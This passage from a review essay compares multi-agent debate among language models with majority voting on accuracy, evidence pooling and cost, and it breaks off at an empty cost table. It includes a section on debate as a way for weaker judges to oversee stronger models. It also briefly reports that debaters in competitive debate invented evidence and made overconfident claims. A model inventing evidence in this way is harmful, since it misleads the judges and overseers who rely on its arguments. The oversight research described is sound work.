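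In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for results like these. They first compared debates among five agents with a vote over the answers the agents gave before any exchange, so the vote used only a fraction of the debate's tokens. The debates had two rounds of exchange, and the results are averages over seven question sets.

| Model | One agent | Debate | Vote over five answers |
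|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Voting's lead with Qwen comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. With Llama, voting led by 2.5 points even without the arithmetic questions. This study is one of the nine in the *PACE* audit, so the audit's average does not independently support its findings.

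In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then looks at the answers from that round, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

Let *p* be the correct answer's share of the agent's weights, *S* the sum of the weights and *N* the number of answers it sees. If the other agents have the same weights, *pN* of the *N* answers will be correct on average. The expected new share is

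(*pS* + *pN*)/(*S* + *N*) = *p*

Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so *p* is 60%. It then sees five answers. If four are correct, the correct answer's share of the weight rises to 10/15, or 67%. If two are correct, the share falls to 8/15, or 53%. On average three are correct, which keeps the share at 9/15, or 60%.

Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value. A single debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average over many debates, each agent ends up as accurate as it began.

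Voting helps when agents make independent mistakes. If five agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two labels, a majority vote over their independent answers is right 68% of the time. If they instead debate until they all agree, and their individual accuracy stays at 60%, the vote is also right only 60% of the time, because all five answers are identical. In this example, debate removes the gain that voting would have provided.

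The argument assumes that the agents' beliefs match on average, which is natural for copies of one model that all read each other's responses. It also assumes that agents treat every answer as one vote, whatever reasoning comes with it. This second assumption excludes the main reason to expect debate to work, which is that a correct argument may be more convincing than a mistaken one. The theorem shows what happens if agents merely count answers, but it doesn't establish that real agents do so.

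The experimental evidence on this is mixed. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But Ferreira and colleagues found almost twice as many helpful changes as harmful ones, so agents did improve by reading each other. Voting gained as much in their tests, so the theorem isn't needed to explain why debate didn't beat it.

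Choi and colleagues also tried rules that favour correct answers. In one version, an agent that had given the right answer could no longer change it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, but the rule requires knowing the right answer in advance. Two other versions don't. One let agents keep any answer that matched the majority, and the other had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. These scored 75.2% and 75.8%, well above ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

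Voting still discards a right answer that isn't the most common one. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) object to majority voting for this reason in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Debate gives a correct minority the chance to persuade the others. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, teams of identical models overturned 43% of wrong first-round majorities, and mixed teams overturned 64%. These corrections weren't enough to put debate ahead of voting overall.

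### Ten agents revising together or alone

In a plain vote, unlike a debate, the agents don't read each other's answers or revise their own. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effects of reading and revising. In their debates, ten copies of a small model each read the other nine's answers and revised their own over three rounds. In the comparison, ten copies also revised their answers over three rounds, but without reading anyone else's. Both versions ended with a vote.

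The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts unusual numbers into school-level maths problems, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics.

| Model | GSM-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, alone | MMLU subjects, debate | MMLU subjects, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

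Debate scored lower in all six comparisons and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Neither gap for Llama was statistically significant.

The large gap for Ministral on GSM-Hard is probably misleading, because the researchers attribute most of its apparent decline to the limit of 350 tokens per agent per turn. Reading other agents' answers led Ministral to write longer ones, and in a trial on the MMLU subjects with the same limit, 82% of its answers were unusable. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for those subjects but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard.

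Except for Qwen on GSM-Hard, each test ran the same 100 questions three times. The published error margins for these tests are about what 300 different questions would give, but repeats add less information than new questions, so the true margins are wider. The most precise result is Qwen's on GSM-Hard, which used 1,017 questions, and the gap there was only 2.2 points.

As in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, messages about unrelated problems worked about as well as relevant ones, and they gave higher scores than real debate in five of the six comparisons. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that worked solutions to other problems may contain useful steps or show the right format. But if the agents were checking the reasoning, reading other answers to the same question should have helped more.

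The agents seem to have followed the majority instead. Qwen's agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time on the MMLU subjects. This includes cases where that answer was correct, so it doesn't measure mistakes. But when the agents debated, an average of 90% of them gave the most common answer, compared with 82% when they revised alone, and the team's accuracy was 6 points lower.

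How often agents correct mistakes and how often they abandon right answers together determine how far an exchange can raise accuracy. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability *f* in each round and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that individual accuracy moves towards

*p*\* = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

For Qwen on the MMLU subjects, *f* was 18.9% and *b* was 12.9%, so *p*\* is 59%. For Llama, they were 15.8% and 21.4%, so *p*\* is 42%. After three rounds, the average accuracy of individual agents was 60% for Qwen and 44% for Llama. If *f* and *b* had stayed the same, further rounds would have added almost nothing.

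Bertalanič and Fortuna found that ten agents answering over three rounds did better when they revised alone than when they revised together. They did not test a plain vote over 30 samples, which would have produced the same number of answers, so their results don't show whether revising was worthwhile.

### A test in which debate came out ahead

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a conclusion more favourable to debate. They tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and allowed each method up to about 20 times the computation of a single pass. A single pass scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%.

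The 1.3-point lead is small for a test of this size, where each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. If both methods answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points by Wang's rule of thumb for paired tests, which is larger than the lead. Random variation alone could explain the disagreement with the other studies.

Wunderlich and colleagues compared each method's score at its best setting, which may also have favoured debate. They could vary both the number of agents and the number of rounds in debate, but only the number of samples in voting, so debate had more chances of a lucky high score.

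Another possible reason is how they measured the budget. They estimated running time, counting both arithmetic and loading the model's weights from memory. A model reads a whole prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time, so reading takes much less time than writing. The best debate used four agents and two rounds, which equals 14 samples under the token formula with *r* at 0.5. The best vote used ten samples, so matching tokens instead of time would have given voting a larger budget. That may not have changed the result, because voting had stopped improving at around ten samples.

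Model size may also matter. Most of the unfavourable results come from models of around 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model may be better at telling a sound argument from a bad one. In Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, debate had a slight lead when every member was strong, which fits this explanation. Choi and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-32B don't support it, since the best debate scored 94.0% on GSM8K and a five-answer vote scored 94.3%.

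Mixture-of-agents, a related method, gives some further support for an effect of model size. In this method, several models write answers, other calls combine and rewrite them in one or more layers, and a final call produces a single answer. It was Wunderlich and colleagues' best method with the 70B model, at 71.4%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with the 8B model from the same family, it trailed voting by 7.2 points on the same benchmark. The tests also differed in other ways, including the number of layers, so size may not be the only cause.

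Wunderlich and colleagues also cite an earlier test on GSM8K by Huang and colleagues, which allowed both methods the same number of answers and found no advantage for debate. They argue that the test tried only one debate setting and that school-level maths is too narrow a task. Both points are fair, but the later tests by Ferreira and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks and still found no general advantage.

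Neither debate nor voting let the small model match the large one in these tests. Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 53% on MMLU-Pro with every form of debate, voting, self-revision and mixture-of-agents tested, while the 70B model scored 64.3% in a single pass. With the same compute as that single pass, the best 8B system was about 13 points behind. The researchers had compressed both models to save memory, which may have hurt the smaller one more.

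### What this means for debate with search

These experiments give every agent the same question and no documents. Adding search, as in fact verification, could favor either debate or voting. Good evidence can make a claim easy enough to verify in a single pass, leaving little for either method to improve. But if every sample is based on the same mistaken article, the samples are likely to repeat its error, and a vote won't remove it.

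Agents in a search-based debate such as Tool-MAD may also have different evidence, a condition that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested separately. But that difference alone doesn't require a debate, because each sample in a vote could search both sources and reach its own answer.

Jeong and colleagues did not test such a vote. Over three rounds, the two agents write six answers and read four of their opponent's, so the formula gives *k* = 6 + 4*r*. If documents make up most of each prompt and *r* is about 0.2, the debate is equivalent to about seven samples. The calls that write queries, score answers and judge unresolved debates would add a few more. Running GPT-4o-mini that many times with both search tools and taking a vote on the label would show how much of Tool-MAD's score depends on the exchange between agents.

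## When can an exchange between models add something a vote cannot?

An exchange can add something when one agent has evidence that the others lack, because a vote can't pass evidence from one agent to another. But models are bad at pooling what they know. In two tests that split the evidence between agents, the agents did much worse after discussion than a single model that read everything. Debate has had clearer successes when a weak model judges the work of a stronger one.

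### When every agent has the same evidence

If several agents receive the same claim and documents, everything they write to each other comes from that material, apart from the random choice of words. A perfect reasoner who had already read the documents would therefore learn nothing more about the right label from the debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a general version of this in *PACE*. It uses mutual information, written I(*A*; *B* | *C*), which measures how much learning *B* reduces the uncertainty about *A* for someone who already knows *C*. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the evidence that all *n* agents share, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ the evidence that each agent has to itself, and *H* the full record of the debate. Then

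if I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | *S*) = 0, then I(*Y*; *H* | *S*) = 0

In words, if the agents' private evidence provides no information about the answer beyond their shared evidence, their messages don't either. This follows because each message depends only on the shared evidence, the sender's private evidence, earlier messages and random choices unrelated to the answer, and processing evidence can lose information about the answer but can't create it.

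Real models reason imperfectly, so one may overlook a date in a document until another agent mentions it. The debate then helps by adding computation rather than evidence, and more samples or a longer chain of reasoning might also have caught the date. So the result rules out only the explanation that agents with identical prompts gain by giving each other new information. It doesn't predict whether debate or voting will do better with the same amount of compute.

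### Where a gain could come from

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes three situations in which communication could raise accuracy, and doesn't claim that there are no others.

- **Split evidence.** Each agent has relevant information that the others lack.
- **An outside check.** Something other than the agents accepts or rejects each change of answer, such as a test that runs a program. Corrections survive and harmful changes mostly don't.
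- **Models that err differently.** Agents built on different models are less likely to be wrong about the same question at the same time.

An exchange can help when agents use different search tools and each finds only part of the evidence. For example, to check the invented claim "The architect of Lindholm Bridge was older than the mayor who opened it," a Wikipedia agent finds the architect's year of birth and a web agent finds the mayor's. Neither can label the claim alone, so both answer "not enough evidence", and a vote returns that label no matter how many samples it includes. If the agents share the two years, both can answer. This may be why Tool-MAD did better when its agents had different tools. But a single model call that read both documents would also have had both years.

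Different errors are a weaker argument for an exchange, because a vote benefits from them too. If *n* answers have a correlation of *ρ* between them, they carry about as much weight as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. In an exploratory test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that the correlation between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B was 0.175 lower than the correlation between samples from one model. Yet a vote that mixed the two models was only 0.3 points more accurate, which is well within chance. As in Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, which did no better by debating than by voting, the difference between models gave no clear reason to let them talk.

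### A test that no agent could pass alone

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested split evidence directly with a hidden profile, a design psychologists developed in the 1980s to study group decisions. In this design, the shared information favours a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know separately.

Each of 200 invented problems had four candidates, scored on ten equally important criteria. Five agents, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B, debated for three rounds. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. The other six favoured the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of them. An agent that read its own information correctly would therefore choose the decoy. In one version, the program replaced the other agents' messages with messages about different problems.

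| Method | Correct answers (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One call, all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Debate, split evidence, irrelevant messages | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Debate, split evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Vote over 5 answers, split evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers, split evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |

Debate beat the vote with nearly the same budget by 17 points, far more than chance would produce, making this the clearest case so far of an exchange doing something a vote could not. Adding more votes only made the decoy more certain to win.

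The agents probably weren't pooling evidence, though. Random guessing would score 25%, more than the debate did. Irrelevant messages also produced a higher score than real ones, although that gap could be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that any interruption could make an agent abandon the decoy, while real messages often led it to return. When all five agents had chosen the decoy, an agent switched away only 4.4% of the time after reading the other four's real messages, compared with 63% after reading irrelevant ones.

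Part of the problem was that agents left out some of their private criteria. Their first messages mentioned about 63% of them, and every agent mentioned everything it had in only 12 of the 200 problems. Debate was right on a third of those 12 and on 17% of the rest. Twelve problems are too few for a reliable estimate, but accuracy evidently stayed far below 92.5% even when the agents disclosed everything.

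Another version gave every agent all the evidence from the second round onwards. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, still below the 90.5% of a 16-sample vote with the full evidence from the start. Some agents apparently kept a first answer based on partial information, or followed others who did.

A reasoning model did even worse at sharing evidence. In a small test on 50 problems, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all of them when given the full evidence and none when the evidence was split among debating agents. About 94% of what it wrote was private reasoning that the other agents couldn't read.

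### The same failure in larger models

These problems are artificial and the main model is small. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a broader test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 hidden-profile tasks.

In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate people across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four know that the two towns have supplies and volunteers and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by combining these facts.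 The right choice is then the hill, which still has a driveway.

Groups of agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups did worse than smaller ones. Neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicted how well it would do in a group.

GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept those on which it scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only its own share. This filter guaranteed a gap before discussion, but the agents could still have closed it by talking. People didn't close it completely either. On three of the tasks, human groups went from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the information. GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the information.

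Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once someone had mentioned it, but they failed to ask what the others might know, so they settled on the option that the shared facts supported. More structured communication improved the results substantially, which suggests that the failure was partly due to the instructions and not only to the models.

### Pooling documents instead of debating them

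For a fact-checker with two search tools, the practical lesson is to put both sets of documents in one prompt before trying a debate, because a debate passes on only the parts that each agent mentions. Jeong and colleagues did not test such a prompt, and the hidden-profile results make that test more important.

Both tests probably exaggerate how much splitting evidence harms fact verification. In both, every partial view is misleading, whereas one good document is often enough to settle a real claim. Their evidence is also short and consistent. When documents contradict each other, separate readers can do better than a single call, as Wang, Prasad and colleagues found with planted errors. Splitting may also be unavoidable if the material is too long for one prompt, or if two organisations can't share their files. In those cases, agents should pass on the relevant passages as well as their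 conclusions.

### When an exchange makes agents less accurate

Whether or not the evidence is split, an exchange can both correct and mislead. Let *a* be the chance that it corrects a wrong agent and *b* the chance that it misleads a right one. If a share *p* of agents are right before an exchange, the share afterwards is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

In this notation, the settling point from the previous section is *p*\* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Agents that start below *p*\* improve through an exchange, while agents that start above it get worse and are better off without one.

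If *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, then *p*\* is 0.75. When 60 of 100 agents start out right, the exchange corrects 12 of the 40 that are wrong and misleads 6 of the 60 that are right, so 66 end up right. When 90 start out right, it corrects 3 and misleads 9, so 84 end up right.

| Exchanges | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 78.2 |

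In this example, an agent with the wrong answer is three times as likely to change it as an agent with the right one. Accuracy still falls in the last column because right agents initially outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so more agents switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Debate could therefore help a cheap model on hard claims but hurt it on easy ones.

Debate may improve accuracy and still do worse than a vote. If three agents each start at 60% accuracy and all agree after two exchanges, they will be right about 70% of the time, compared with 73% for a nine-sample vote on a two-label claim.

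The formula treats *a* and *b* as constants, but in a real debate they depend on how many of the other agents are right, and probably on how obvious the mistake is. A model may also change its answer simply because the program prompted it again. If agents ignored each other and drew fresh answers, corrections and new mistakes would be equally common on average, and the measured values of *a* and *b* would not reflect persuasion at all. A study that measures them therefore needs a control in which agents revise alone.

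The same reasoning applies to an outside check that lets through a share *s* of good changes and a share *w* of bad ones. Then *a* becomes *as* and *b* becomes *bw*. With agents that start at 90% in the example above, the exchange helps if *w* is less than a third of *s*. A check that accepts every good change therefore needs to block more than two thirds of the bad ones. If it blocks all of them, *p*\* is 1 and accuracy can only rise.

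In another exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the requirements of each of 80 short Python tasks among three agents and used unit tests as the outside check. Agents that debated with real messages solved 8.7 percentage points more of the tasks than agents given irrelevant messages, but the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 18.8, which includes zero. When the task is to verify facts, a program can confirm that a quotation appears in a document, but not that the document is right.

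### What makes a model change its answer

An exchange raises accuracy if good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examined debates to find what persuades a model. In each debate, three copies of the same model answered independently and then debated for three rounds. In a control, each copy revised its own answers alone. The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions covering knowledge, reasoning, moral judgment and safety.

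In one experiment, the researchers showed an agent only part of a message from an agent that disagreed with it. They then measured the ratio of the probability the agent gave the other's answer to the probability it gave its own earlier answer. For Qwen, this ratio rose by a factor of about 1.8 when the agent saw only the other's answer and about 3.7 when it saw only the reasoning.

Batra and colleagues' agents therefore did more than count answers, which is all Choi and colleagues' theorem assumes they do. But Batra and colleagues measured influence, and a well-written argument can influence agents even when it is wrong.

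When the researchers relabelled another agent's response as the reading agent's own, without changing the text, the ratio moved towards that response by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. Agents therefore give extra weight to their own earlier answers, which may help them keep a right answer or stop them from correcting a wrong one.

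The description of the other agent also affected how persuasive it was. Calling it a tenured professor had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama and a moderate one on Gemma. Describing it as having a strong record on similar questions had a larger effect on all three models than giving it high status. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than an agent with no description. Putting record above status is sensible, and the result suggests that a debate could benefit from telling agents how reliable each source has been. This would not help copies of one model reading the same evidence, since they do not differ in reliability.

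Agents often settled on a new answer before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made them answer immediately after reading the other messages. Among agents that later changed their answers, 49% to 65% already gave their eventual answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. Much of the explanation that follows such a change probably justifies it after the fact, though a reader of the transcript could easily mistake it for an independent check.

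On questions with a right answer, group debate scored only 1.2 points above a vote over the first answers with Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points above it with Llama, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate wrote twelve answers per question and the vote used three, so the gain does not show that debate would beat a vote with the same budget. In debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than in the control. When a debate began with two agents against one and ended in agreement, the agents settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

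Longer debates removed nearly all of the agents' independence. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters by the formula above, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents revising alone.

Other evidence suggests that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones within groups of identical models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of model judges discussed a debate they had read. In panels of identical models, judges who were alone or in a small minority with the right answer gave it up more often than judges in the minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is a better argument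 for mixing models in a discussion than lower error correlation alone.

Models in a debate can also disagree a lot without changing their answers, so the tone of a transcript seems a poor guide to whether any of them reconsidered. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran groups of two or three recent models on 50 political and social questions with no correct answer. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile instructions. Yet models ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Agents checking claims may change their answers more often, because opinion questions have no fact that could settle them and some models in the study may have agreed from the start.

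### Competing, agreeing or collaborating

The instructions agents receive can change what they contribute to a debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared three kinds of debate on error detection, or deciding whether another model's response contains a mistake. One of the three tasks involved checking responses about claims against supplied evidence, which is close to fact verification.

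Each debate paired two different models from a group that included GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1. A judge that could always tell which of the two was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

- In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned position before a judge.
- Consensus-seeking debate follows Du and colleagues' approach, with models revising towards agreement.
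- In collaborative debate, the models try to supply what the other has missed. They quote their evidence, which a program checks for exact matches, concede correct points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are.

Chen and colleagues scored the results with F2, which combines precision (*P*, the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (*R*, the share of real errors reported):

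F2 = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*)

The formula favours recall. A precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 give 0.71, while the reverse gives 0.54.

Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone in four of the six pairs. The debaters invented evidence, misread the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Consensus-seeking debate scored close to the average of the two models, because the stronger one often gave up a correct judgment to reach agreement. Only collaborative debate beat the stronger model on average. Chen and colleagues report that it also beat repeated sampling and voting with the same token budget.

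Some of the competitive version's large loss may come from scoring with F2, which penalises missed errors heavily. A debater defending a flawed response makes the judge more likely to accept it and so miss the error. The heavy penalty still suits this task, which is meant to prevent missed errors.

Chen and colleagues also argue from game theory that a debater whose only goal is to win has no reason to be informative. A competitive debate can therefore reach an equilibrium where the messages carry no information about the answer and neither side gains by changing its strategy. Debaters that seek consensus filter out useful disagreements. Debaters that aim to inform the judge avoid both problems.

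This argument has two weaknesses. The definitions assume that collaborative debaters try to be informative, but prompting a model to do so doesn't guarantee that it will. The formal ranking also compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of the other two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate can do well in a good equilibrium.

The experiments are better evidence, but they changed several things at once. The quotation check is a modest outside check of the kind described earlier, and a single model could use it too. Testing a single model that must quote, criticise and rate its own answer would show how much of the gain depends on having a second model.

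### A weak judge with stronger debaters

Debate was originally proposed as a method of oversight. Tests of that use measure whether a weaker judge makes better decisions after reading an argument between stronger models. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments from only one model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two earlier studies, both from 2024. Khan and colleagues used questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate beat consultancy, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, and found smaller gains. Much of debate's early success therefore came from debaters quoting a text that the judge didn't have.

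Consultancy was also a weak baseline in some of these studies, because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to argue for something it thought was false.

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. A second copy of it, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree.
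3. Both explain their positions and respond to each other.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check. The last column shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy.

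| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

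The three large gains are statistically significant. Qwen's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt because consultancy did better, but it remained significant. In all three cases, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic was no better at this, although its model solved more problems. The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. In the successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from full debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate.

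*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which a critic changed the judge's verdict. The task was to build a tree, a branching network, with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the right limit and suggested testing *n* = 3 with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

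In the other example, a critic correctly noted that a program failed when *n* was 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for that case. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program.

In the successful pairs, keeping only the critic's first message made no measurable difference. The full and shortened versions gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. The improvement came from one independent criticism that the judge could check, so it's misleading to credit the back-and-forth of a debate.

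The explanation is still tentative because it rests on five pairs. The pairs in which debate worked also contained the most capable models, so general ability may account for some of the pattern. The tasks are also better suited to criticism than fact verification is, because a judge can't settle whether a source is reliable by tracing an example.

Carro and colleagues ran a test closer to fact-checking. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific or technical developments, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only modestly better than chance. Hearing from one adviser didn't help. By design, about half of the human judges had started with a mistaken belief about the topic, so part of the improvement from debate came from correcting that belief.

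Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less to add.

### Why helping a judge is a different achievement

A weak judge that improves by reading stronger debaters relies on their ability. In the pairs where debate worked, the judge's score ended within 3 points of the critic's, so the critic's skill approximately limited how well the judge could do. In a team made of copies of one cheap model, no member is stronger than the others, and the critic is on average exactly as good as the judge. Under Elasky and colleagues' condition, we should not expect adding a critic to help such a team unless the critic has something else to offer, such as a document that the judge hasn't read.

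The two tasks also have different aims. In oversight, the user already has a strong model's answer and wants to know whether to trust it, and the method involves running the strong model several times. A user of GPT-4o-mini wants to avoid running a stronger model at all. Evidence that Gemini 3 Flash can judge Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions more accurately doesn't show that several copies of Flash could produce them.

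Tool-MAD's judge is the same model as its debaters and receives all their documents, so the debaters are no more capable than the judge and have no information it lacks. They can still point it to the right passage, but prompting the judge to identify the relevant passages before giving its verdict might do the same.

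## What does a debate among cheap models cost?

One Tool-MAD verdict takes 10 to 31 calls to GPT-4o-mini. At OpenAI's prices, those calls can still cost less than a single GPT-4o call with the same kind of documents as input. But a web search costs the same with either model, so in a debate that runs for several rounds, the extra searches can cost more than the smaller model saves.

### The calls behind one verdict

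Jeong and colleagues don't report total tokens or cost, so the count below is reconstructed from their algorithm, assuming each agent needs five model calls per round: one for the query, one for the answer, two for the faithfulness score and one for answer relevance.

Two agents therefore make 10 calls if the debate ends after one round, and 31 if it runs for three rounds and goes to the judge. Each agent also searches once per round, for a total of two to six searches per debate, half of them on the live web.

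The average number of calls depends on how often debates stop early, which Jeong and colleagues don't report. If half the debates ended after one round, a quarter ended after two, and a quarter went to the judge, the average would be about 18.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the larger model costs *R* times as much per token as the small one, and the cheap system uses *m* times as many tokens. If both sides read and write in the same proportions, the cheap system's bill is *m*/*R* times the larger model's. It saves money only if

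*m* < *R*

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10.00. GPT-4o costs 16.7 times as much for both, so GPT-4o-mini could use up to 16 times as many tokens and still be cheaper.

A debate usually reads far more than it writes, though, and both models charge four times as much for writing. The rule then needs a separate multiple for each. If *s* is the share of the larger model's bill that pays for reading, the cheap system saves money when

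*s* × *m*(read) + (1 − *s*) × *m*(written) < *R*

Suppose the instructions and claim take 200 tokens, the three documents from a search take 1,500, and an answer or a list of statements takes 200. Suppose also that a query takes 20 tokens and the relevance questions take 80. A debate that ends after one round then reads 9,200 tokens and writes 1,400, while a debate with three rounds and a judge reads about 39,600 and writes 4,200.

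GPT-4o answering from memory would read 200 tokens and write 200. The one-round debate reads 46 times as many tokens and writes 7 times as many. Reading makes up 20% of GPT-4o's bill, so the weighted multiple is 0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.8, just under the limit of 16.7. The full debate's weighted multiple is 56.4, so it costs more than three times as much as GPT-4o.

If GPT-4o also reads one set of documents from each source, it costs more to run, and the multiples fall to 3.7 and 14.1. The debate is then cheaper in both cases, although the full debate saves only about 15%.

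### Search fees

OpenAI charges one cent per web search ($10 per 1,000), whichever model is used. In the example, GPT-4o's answer from memory costs a quarter of a cent. A debate that uses even one search therefore costs at least four times as much, however cheap its models are.

The fee can be added to the rule. If the cheap system makes *n* more paid searches than the larger model, each search costs *f*, and the larger model's tokens cost *c*, the limit on the weighted multiple becomes

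*R* × (1 − *nf*/*c*)

When GPT-4o reads documents from both sources, its tokens cost one cent, the same as a search. One extra search therefore lowers the limit to zero. The debate saves money only if it ends in the first round, after each side has searched the web once.

The table gives the cost per claim in US cents, using the same assumed lengths. It also includes a newer pair of models. OpenAI listed the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40 in November, which is 80 times as much.

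| System | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, tokens only | With search fees | Luna and Astra, tokens only | With search fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
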